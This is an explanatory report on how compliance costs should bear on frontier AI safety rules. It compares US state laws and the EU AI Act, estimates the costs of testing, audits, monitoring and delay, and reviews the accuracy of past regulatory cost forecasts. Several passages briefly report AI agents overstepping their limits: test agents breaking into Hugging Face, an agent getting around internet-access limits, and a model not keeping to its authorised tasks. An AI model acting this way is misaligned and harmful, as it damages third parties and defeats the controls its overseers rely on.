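# Whether costs to AI developers justify weaker safety standards, and how transition costs should count

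## What does it mean for cost to limit a safety standard?

A safety standard for frontier AI is a requirement, in law or in a company's own policy, to assess, reduce or report the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train these models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), spend money, staff time and computing power to meet these standards, and may have to delay releasing a model. They cite these costs when they ask for weaker rules, later deadlines or exemptions, and governments sometimes agree. Regulators of factories, mines and cars faced the same requests long before AI regulation, and much of the reasoning that people now apply to AI comes from those older disputes.

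Suppose a regulator requires a developer to let outside specialists test each new model before release. The specialists would spend some weeks trying to get the model to help with a weapon or break into a computer network, and the developer could not sell the model until they finished. The developer replies that this costs too much. It might mean that it has no secure place for outsiders to work on an unreleased model and cannot build one by the deadline. It might mean that the testers' fees, which recur with every model, exceed the test's value, or that a rival will get to market first. A small developer might mean only that Google can afford the testing and it cannot. Any of these complaints could be true, but they do not all support the same change to the rule.

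A similar dispute took place in Washington in 2026. In May, Politico published a draft executive order that proposed a 90-day window in which the federal government could examine the most advanced models before release. The version President Trump signed in June asks for about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites Craig McDonogh, the founder of Ethicore Advisors, who says Trump had planned to sign the longer version in late May but held off after objections from industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. That is one consultant's account of the motive, but whatever the reason, the signed version shortens the wait for each model by up to 60 days.

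### What the rules now ask of developers

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI that share most of their wording. All three apply to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and they put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also issue a transparency report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's law leaves the protection of employees who report dangers to other statutes, while the other two laws include it.

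California's law, SB 53, came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws, shows that the statute's requirements on outside testing are light. A developer has to describe in its framework how it approaches the use of third parties to assess risk, and state in its transparency report how far third-party evaluators took part, which could be not at all.

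The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same plan and adds a register. Large developers must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of running the scheme. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open, that filings are due by 1 January 2027, and that the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

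Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure duties, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Governor Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and no earlier state AI law had required such audits. Most provisions start on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Short press accounts can obscure this delay. For example, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists the audits among the duties of a law that starts in 2027.

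In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

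The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page voluntary commitment from September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the companies whose executives signed. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

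| Rule | Start | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No duty to use one; the developer discloses how far it did | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No duty to use one; the developer discloses how far it did | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
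| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Yearly audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | The provider must evaluate models with systemic risk, but may do so itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
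| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | None | Independent auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | None |

In all three states the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of the three state laws requires outsiders to test a model before release, which was the duty in the opening example. The Illinois audit examines the company once a year, regardless of what it is releasing.

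### Strictness, timing and coverage

Cost can change how strict a duty is, when it starts, or whom it covers. A duty's strictness depends on who does the testing, for how long and how thoroughly. The June order's cut from 90 days to 30 changes strictness rather than timing, because the shorter window applies to every model for as long as the order stands. A change of timing moves only the duty's start date. A change of coverage exempts some developers and leaves the duty and its start date the same for the rest.

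New York changed the strictness and the timing of its AI safety law together. The bill that the legislature passed would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so it would have taken effect in mid-March 2026. The amended act moved that date back about nine and a half months, to 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this gives developers more time to assess their obligations and comply. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text also reduced the requirements on developers, after pressure from the technology industry. Developers' need for more time to prepare is a reason to delay the law but not to lighten its duties, because the lighter duties will remain long after every developer is ready.

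California's legislature explained its choice of coverage in the statute's findings, which call for a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. So the exemption rests on a judgement about present risk as well as cost, and the legislature could end it if the risk changed, even if the cost stayed the same.

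Arguments about cost often slide from one of these changes to another. Written out in steps, the developer's complaint in the opening example is roughly this:

1. Independent testing before release would cost the developer an amount C.
2. The developer ought not to have to bear C.
3. Therefore the rule ought not to require independent testing.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises without a third, that only dropping the test would spare the developer C. This third premise is often false. If C is mostly the expense of getting a secure facility ready in three months, a later start date would remove much of it and leave the test intact. If C would ruin only a company with forty employees, exempting companies that small would be enough. The argument for dropping or shortening the test is strongest when C recurs with every model and falls on the large developers the rule is meant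 for. Even then, anyone making the argument must defend the second premise, and legal systems disagree about how much cost is too much.

The argument can also shift in the opposite direction. A developer that objects to the test itself may ask for an extra year instead, because legislators find that easier to grant. When the year ends, the developer will still object to the test. Similarly, a large developer may cite the hardship of start-ups. If that hardship is real, it supports an exemption for start-ups, which the large developer could not use.

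### What compliance cost consists of

Compliance cost is everything a developer gives up to meet a standard and would not have given up otherwise. This baseline matters a lot in AI because the leading developers already do much of what the laws require. The California legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 also lets a developer satisfy the transparency duty through its system card, the document that companies usually publish with a new model. For a developer with a thorough system card, the cost of that duty is only the cost of adding whatever the card left out.

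But past conduct is an imperfect guide to what a developer would have done without the law. A company that publishes a framework this year might have dropped it the next if money had run short or a competitor had dropped its own. In that case the law does cost the company something, but it also keeps the framework in place.

Compliance cost consists of transition cost and recurring cost. A developer pays transition cost once, to move from its old practice to the new one. Under the Illinois law, this would include drafting the first framework and setting up a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously. The developer pays recurring cost every year or for every model: the annual audit, the annual review of the framework, the state's fee, and the report with each release.

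One-time and recurring costs need to be listed separately. Suppose the developer in the opening example spends $4 million once on a secure facility and on training staff to run it, then pays testers $1 million for each of the three models it releases a year. It spends $7 million in the first year and $3 million in each year after that. A lobbyist who gives $7 million as the annual cost of testing more than doubles the true figure for every year but the first, while a legislator who cites only $3 million leaves out the $4 million the developer needs up front.

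Delay cost is the loss from training, using or releasing a model later than the developer otherwise would have. It depends heavily on how a rule schedules its steps. SB 53 allows a developer to publish its transparency report when it releases the model, so the report need not delay the release if staff write it in time. A month of government access before release may well delay it, unless the developer can use that month for work it had to do anyway. Delay can also be one-off or recurring. If a release slips because the secure facility is unfinished, the loss is part of the transition, whereas a fixed waiting period delays each new model. Adding "delay" to a transition figure that already includes it counts the same loss twice.

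### Private costs, social costs and transfers

The developer's loss can differ greatly from society's, and delay is the clearest example. Suppose that four weeks of testing costs the developer $10 million in profit on a new model (the figures are again invented). Some customers buy from a rival in the meantime, which raises the rival's profit by $7 million, and others go without. Customers as a group suffer a loss they would value at $2 million, because they have a model they like less or none at all. Society's loss from the delay is therefore $5 million.

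The private cost of the delay is the developer's own loss of $10 million. Of this, $7 million is a transfer to a rival, which leaves society as a whole no poorer. The social cost is the net loss to everyone. The developer loses $10 million, the rival gains $7 million and the customers lose $2 million, so the social cost is $5 million, half of what the developer would report. The social cost could also exceed the private cost, for instance if customers lost a great deal and rivals gained little.

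Illinois and New York both charge large developers for the running of their schemes. The charge itself is a transfer, but it pays for the work of officials who could have been doing something else, and that work is a real social cost. A fine is also a transfer from the developer to the state, but it is not a compliance cost, because a developer pays it for failing to comply.

All of these sums leave out the harm the test is meant to prevent. An external cost is a harm or risk that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients are harmed even though they never bought anything from the developer. That harm won't appear in the developer's accounts unless a court or a liability rule puts it there. The state laws target extreme external costs. They define catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident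 will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and all three explicitly exclude falls in share value from that damage.

Delay can also harm outsiders. If a model would have helped researchers find a drug, and four weeks of testing delay the drug by four weeks, some patients wait longer for it. Their loss is part of the social cost of the test, though neither the developer nor its rival records it in its accounts.

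## What does it cost a frontier developer to meet safety standards?

A developer faces six main costs in meeting safety standards: staff time for documentation, model evaluations, auditors' fees, security for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy and run), computing power for safeguards, and sometimes delays. Public figures for the smaller costs are given to the nearest euro, but the best evidence for the larger ones is often a remark by the company that paid them.

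### Documentation and evaluation: an estimate from 2023

In December 2023, EU negotiators were about to settle the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and nobody was sure what the rules would cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft of those rules, because it was the strictest version under negotiation. The article never became law, so the estimate is a guide to the cost of the present Act only where the duties are similar. The Future Society itself wanted binding rules for these models, and it took its results to mean that the EU could safely go further than the negotiators were planning.

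The estimate covers only the work that Article 28b would have added to what developers already did. For internal evaluation of a model that takes 10^24 computing operations to train, The Future Society assumed five extra staff for three months: three operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year, and two researchers on €424,906, a salary it took from an Anthropic job advertisement because it was the highest it could find. Their pay for the three months comes to about €362,500. The Future Society assumed that each tenfold increase in training compute makes the evaluation a third longer, so a 10^26 model needs the same team for 5.33 months, at a cost of €644,042.

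For external evaluation, The Future Society assumed outside experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, a flat fee of €30,000, and the time of one and a half of the developer's own staff to assist. A 10^24 model would need a month of this and a 10^26 model three months. It also assumed a 90% chance that a 10^26 model would fail its first evaluation, so it budgeted for 1.9 evaluations on average, for a total of €410,201. Documentation and a quality management system (the written procedures by which a company checks its own compliance) add €360,000 whatever the size of the model.

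| | 10^24 model | 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | about €0.82 million | about €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1.99 billion |
| Share of investment, as The Future Society gives it | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The 10^26 column matters most today, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to models of at least that size. The Future Society counted no models that large in 2023. The 0.07% is €1.41 million divided by €1.99 billion. The percentage is about twenty times higher for the smaller model because the investment shrinks far more than the compliance work does.

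The percentage looks smaller because the €1.99 billion investment includes about €1.94 billion for the full purchase price of chips and other hardware, which a developer keeps and can use for other models. The Future Society defended this choice on the ground that raising the capital is what holds developers back. If the same hardware trained four models in turn, each would account for about €536 million of investment, and compliance would still be only 0.26% of that. Spending has also grown since then. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. The compliance cost of €1.41 million for each model evaluated is about $1.5 million at the exchange rate The Future Society used, or 0.02% of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing capacity.

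A bigger problem is that the estimate omits the costs of protecting the weights, of running safeguards while people use the model, and of delay. The Future Society deliberately left out much safety work because developers were already doing it. Leaving out delay is harder to justify, since the estimate's own assumptions imply a lot of it. If nine in ten of the largest models fail their first external evaluation, most developers will have to wait for the result of a second before they can sell. The Future Society counted the fees and wages for that second round but not the cost of the wait.

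### Testing and audits at 2026 prices

Evaluation has become harder and more expensive since then. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, larger tests were using more and more computing power, and some outside testers were getting days with a new model where they used to get weeks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which the model would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws, known as zero-days, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

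If the benchmark needed twenty zero-days (an invented number), those alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, roughly The Future Society's total for a 10^26 model. A developer could spread that cost over only a few models, because models soon score too highly on a benchmark for it to distinguish between them. One frontier company suggested to Canal that it would be cheaper to let the model look for new flaws on the open internet. The developer would then not have to buy zero-days, but an untested model would be probing other people's software.

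Developers' current spending on evaluation is a poor guide to what adequate evaluation would cost. According to Axios, outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Developers' costs are low partly because the testing is so limited. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the limited testing to testers' dependence on companies that give them access voluntarily. A law that guaranteed testers several weeks and enough computing power would cost more than today's practice, and the difference would be a real cost of the law.

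The price of an independent audit is harder to find out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028, so there is no going rate under that law yet either. Brundage and colleagues do describe the work involved, sorting audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors take less on trust and examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally. The top two levels are not yet technically feasible.

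As a rough estimate, ten auditors at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day would cost $1.8 million for 60 days of work, or $6.6 million a year if they worked 220 days. Full-time work may be closer to what Brundage and colleagues have in mind, because they warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They want periodic deep reviews, further reviews after major releases and incidents, and automated monitoring in between.

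The main cost of admitting auditors may come from exposing trade secrets rather than from the auditors' fees. Auditors at the higher levels need to see how a company trains its models, how it divides its computing power and what its staff say in interviews, and developers regard much of this as their most valuable secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic faced this problem when they promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks both companies have fallen short of the full promise because they have intellectual property to hide, and protecting it makes the arrangement "expensive and annoying". Secure rooms and supervised access cost money, but the larger worry is a leak to a competitor, and nobody can reliably estimate in advance what that would cost.

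### Security, safeguards and staff

The best public evidence on what it takes to protect model weights comes from Anthropic, and it is mostly about time. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic now requires its most sensitive training to take place on groups of computers with tightly restricted access, and that it is replacing outside software with its own where it can. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that Anthropic found and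 fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work takes engineers and machines, but any estimate of its cost in money would be a guess.

There is a clearer figure for safeguards that use computing power, but only one, and it comes from the company concerned. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. OpenAI then paused some of its training and added monitoring. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring increases the computing power it needs by about 20% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The estimate does not cover misuse classifiers, the programs that screen customers' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content. The computing power these add depends on their size relative to the model they guard, and a small classifier could add much less than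 20%.

The dollar cost of a 20% monitoring overhead depends on how much of its computing a developer has to monitor. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. For a developer of that size, the overhead would cost $2 billion a quarter if it had to monitor everything it ran, but $20 million if it had to monitor only the riskiest 1%. A rule that requires "monitoring" without specifying its scope could impose either cost.

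The accounting cost can also understate what the developer gives up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs to research, customers or internal use, and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply. In a shortage, chips used to run a monitor cannot serve customers or train models. The developer can buy more capacity, but it costs more at short notice. Asianet Newsable reports that $5 billion of capacity Anthropic obtained through short-term commitments cost significantly more than multi-year contracts would have, and that this was a main cause of its operating loss in the quarter. A developer that has a year's notice of a monitoring rule can buy the extra capacity at the lower price.

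Gan, an economist, built a model that converts lost research computing into lost time. It assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power used, so halving the computing power cuts the speed to 71% rather than 50%. A programme that would have taken 18 months then takes about 25 and a half. The delay is smaller if the developer's total computing power is growing, because the slower programme has more of it in its later months. Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months, which cuts the delay from 7.5 months to 4.1. In the same model, if monitoring added OpenAI's 20% to the cost of all research computing, the same chips would provide 17% less research computing and an 18-month programme would finish about one month late. Gan took several of the model's numbers from a published scenario and assumed others, so the one-month delay illustrates the conversion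 and is not a forecast for OpenAI.

Developers have also moved staff to safety work. Constantin reports that Anthropic recently moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend), security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capability leads. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the second group is about 2% of them. At the top salary in The Future Society's estimate, 100 people would cost €42 million a year, thirty times that estimate's total for one model. Anthropic was already paying these people, but it gives up the work they would have done on the next model, which for a company's senior researchers is probably worth far more than their pay.

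Gan cites Anthropic's own figure that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. One week is thin evidence, and the figure doesn't show how much Anthropic added that year. If the share held for a whole quarter, and research took half of Anthropic's $10 billion, safety research would have used about $300 million of computing power in three months. This is not the cost of complying with a law, because no law in force requires a developer to devote a set share of its computing power to safety research.

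### Delay

Delay is easy to leave out of a cost estimate because developers don't receive a bill for it, but it is the item they now talk about most. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Constantin reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that Anthropic will use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse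 classifiers improve, which has delayed some launches.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, doubts that the delay cost Anthropic much. It notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The commentary accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its point about verification is good, but the rise in the shares proves little. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as the commentary notes, and investors had known since October that Anthropic had put off pretraining by more than a month. The autumn releases don't show that the delay cost nothing, because any loss from starting training six weeks late would come in 2027, when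 the model is due to reach customers.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents. In August it announced that it had stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. In September the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around limits on its internet access. Days later Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

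A developer that releases a model late keeps selling its older ones, so it loses only the extra revenue the new model would have earned. If the developer earns R a day now and the new model would raise that by a fraction g, it loses g × R × d when release slips by d days and nothing else changes.

Financial Express reports revenue of $16.96 billion for Anthropic in the 92 days to 30 September 2026, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, six weeks of revenue is $7.7 billion. Anthropic would lose that much from a six-week delay only if the new model would have doubled its revenue. If the model would have added 10%, the loss would be $774 million. The table also shows what a company of Anthropic's size would lose if it could not sell the model for 30 or 90 days, which are about the lengths of government access in the signed and draft versions of Trump's executive order.

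| Revenue the new model would add | 30 days | Six weeks | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $55 million | $77 million | $166 million |
| 10% | $553 million | $774 million | $1.7 billion |
| 100% | $5.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $16.6 billion |

Six weeks of total revenue would be a safe ceiling for most companies, since few products double a large company's sales. It is less safe for Anthropic because its revenue has grown so quickly. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.56 billion in the second quarter, so revenue grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $17 billion in the third. New models were not the only reason for this growth. But if one late model delays all its successors, the developer also loses six weeks of the growth they would have brought, and g could be more than 1.

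Other considerations lower the figure. The table shows lost revenue, but the developer's actual loss is profit, since serving the extra customers would have used computing power that it could put to other uses. If half the extra revenue would have been spent on serving those customers, the lost profit is half the amount in the table. The developer may also recover some of the lost time. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has continued small-scale research during the delay, and better preparation could make the training run faster.

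Even so, delay can cost far more than documentation and evaluation. The Future Society's $1.5 million estimate for these is about a fiftieth of the loss from a six-week delay to a model that adds 1% to revenue, and about a five-hundredth of the loss for one that adds 10%. For Anthropic, the two costs would be equal only if the new model raised revenue by 0.02%. The Future Society's figures for salaries and fees would therefore have to be far too low to change which cost is larger. Even a bill a hundred times higher would be less than one day of Anthropic's revenue. Evidence from older industries bears on whether forecasts like this one tend to be too high or too low.

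When The Future Society priced failed evaluations, it left out the cost of delay, which can be estimated with the same arithmetic. It added about €194,000 to the bill for a 10^26 model to cover the likely second round. It also assumed that an evaluation takes three months and that 90% of models have to repeat it, which adds an average of 2.7 months of waiting. For a developer with Anthropic's revenue and a model that would add 10% to it, that wait costs about $1.5 billion if the model cannot go on sale until it passes, thousands of times the added fee. A regulator could reduce this cost without lowering the pass mark by letting the developer correct the fault and repeat only the part of the evaluation that the model failed.

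### Waiting before a model helps to build the next one

Some of the waits that Anthropic has adopted or proposed do not delay sales. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for security and safety research. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their own successors without human involvement. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants the law to make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency could extend that wait.

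This proposal and the 90-day window in the draft executive order would cost a developer very different amounts. Amodei's wait applies only to using the model in capability research, so the developer could sell the model during the wait if it had met the other requirements. Its researchers would keep using the older model, and the developer would lose only the speed that the new one would have added.

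If research with the new model goes s times as fast as research with the old one, a wait of w days sets researchers back by w − w/s days, because the work they do during the wait would have taken w/s days with the new model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, s is 1.25, and a 14-day wait sets them back about three days, a 60-day wait 12 days, and a 90-day wait 18 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same three waits set them back 7, 30 and 45 days.

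So the rule slows a developer more as the danger it addresses grows. When a new model helps only a little with research, the wait hardly slows the developer, and there is also little self-improvement to prevent. When the model helps a great deal, the developer loses nearly the whole wait with every generation. If AI goes on taking over research work, the same 14-day rule may slow developers much more in its third year than in its first. Constantin notes that a few weeks before the essay, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research.

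### What a rule adds to what developers already do

No law required Anthropic to delay pretraining, move its staff or wait 14 days, so none of these is a cost of regulation. But they help show what a similar rule might cost a company that would not have taken the step voluntarily. A legally required wait of 60 days would add 46 days to Anthropic's current 14, and a 90-day wait would add 76. If the new model makes research 25% faster, the extra wait would lose Anthropic about 9 to 15 days of progress per generation.

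The distinction matters most for security. A developer whose weights are stolen loses an asset it has spent billions on, so it has good reason to protect them even without a law. Anthropic's prospectus presented the delay as a defence of its intellectual property as well as its weights. For such a company, a legal duty to protect weights would add only the cost of the extra protection the law requires, though that could still be large. A company has less reason to pay to prevent the harm a stolen model might do to other people than to prevent its own losses.

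As thezvi observes, the major developers already test their models before release, and outside testing has become normal too. Anyone estimating what a testing rule would cost the industry needs to know how many developers already run the required tests. Multiplying the full cost of a test by the number of companies overstates the total if some of them already run it.

Most of the evidence about how much developers would do if left alone comes from companies with a stake in the answer, so it is hard to judge. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The best example is probably Mythos, a model that the company held back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months. But thezvi's reading of the prospectus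 was that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks after filing it, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down alone, at least a little. A chief executive addressing legislators wants to show that safety comes first, while a company writing a prospectus has to reassure investors and also warn them of risks. The firmest evidence is therefore what appears in both settings, such as the delay to pretraining.

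OpenAI's pauses should be counted differently. Its August pause resulted from a safety failure, and a developer with better safeguards might have avoided it. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, avoiding a two-week delay to a model that would add 10% to sales is worth about $258 million. If stronger containment cost less than that and would have prevented the breach, it would have saved the developer money, even without counting the harm to Hugging Face. Estimates of a safety rule's cost should subtract such savings, though they are uncertain because no one can say which incident a particular safeguard would have stopped.

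The items also overlap, so adding up every figure in the news would overstate the total. When Anthropic moves a senior researcher from pretraining to security, the main loss is slower progress on the next model. An analyst who also counts a six-week delay, caused partly by the smaller pretraining team, counts the same loss twice. The total can include the researcher's salary if the company hires a replacement, but otherwise it should include only the move's effect on the release date.

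## How accurate are cost estimates made before a rule takes effect?

Most cost figures cited in debates over AI safety rules are forecasts, because few of the rules have been in force for long. For older rules, economists can compare the forecast with what firms actually spent. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) made this comparison for 28 rules, mainly on pollution and workplace safety, in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for only 3.

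A rule's total cost can come in below the forecast because the rule achieved less than planned, so a low total isn't by itself a reason to discount other forecasts. Suppose a state expects ten AI developers to buy an audit at $1 million each, but only six do, because the other four turn out to be too small for the law to cover or ignore it. The total is $6 million instead of $10 million because there were fewer audits, although each one cost exactly what the state predicted.

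Harrington and colleagues found that errors of this kind explained why their results for total cost differed from those for cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the two American agencies that issued most of the rules, often forecast unit costs accurately. When their forecasts were wrong, they were too low about as often as too high.

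An earlier draft, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), gives a fuller breakdown for 25 of the rules. It counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of it or within the forecast's own error range. By that standard, regulators overestimated total cost for 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and estimated it accurately for 5, while the evidence on the other 6 was too thin to judge. (The draft's abstract gives 6 underestimates, but its table lists that number under unit cost.) EPA and OSHA overestimated unit cost in 6 cases and underestimated it in 6. State and foreign agencies overestimated it in 6 cases out of 7.

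The sample may also exaggerate how often regulators overestimate costs. Eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives, such as permits that firms can trade or charges for driving into a city, and regulators overestimated the cost of at least seven of them. Such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation, but economists like to study them. None of the AI laws in force in California, New York, Illinois or the EU works that way, so the even split at EPA and OSHA is probably a better guide to AI than the overall count of 14 to 3.

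Forecasts of benefits can also be inaccurate. The Cato Institute reports on a later project at Resources for the Future, the research group where Harrington and his colleagues worked. The project found that regulators had overestimated benefits by 25% or more for 10 of 22 rules or requirements, underestimated them for 6 and been fairly accurate for the other 6. A legislator who lowers a rule's estimated cost because such estimates tend to be too high should therefore ask whether its estimated benefits need lowering too.

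### The vinyl chloride standard

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, was killing workers by early 1974. On 5 April OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 parts per million (ppm) in workplace air. Four days later, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1975), a laboratory reported cancer in mice at that concentration. The Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site, quotes a working group of the Manufacturing Chemists' Association that had already called anything below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet" in March.

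In October OSHA set the permanent limit at 1 ppm without publishing a cost estimate of its own. The most credible forecast came from its technical consultant, who put the total at about $1 billion and doubted that the industry could comply at all. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for Congress, found that the main industries complied within 18 months and spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. Most of what they did was predictable, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. They also used a less predictable process called stripping, which reached the market within a year and improved the production of PVC resin while reducing workers' exposure.

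The industry had challenged OSHA's vinyl chloride standard in court and lost. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* observed that the judges dealt "almost cursorily" with whether firms could comply. OSHA turned out to be right, but it took a risk, and one success doesn't show that the next industry to call a rule impossible will be wrong. The Office of Technology Assessment also warned against using the case to judge OSHA's later forecasts, because OSHA had since begun to publish fuller analyses and let outsiders challenge them earlier.

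Its other cases show how many different things can make a forecast miss.

| OSHA standard | Forecast | Actual | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills modernised to compete with foreign firms, and the new machines made less dust |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Smelters relied on respirators and hygiene instead of cleaning the air |
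| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals went further than the standard required |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Foundries switched to resins that contained less formaldehyde |

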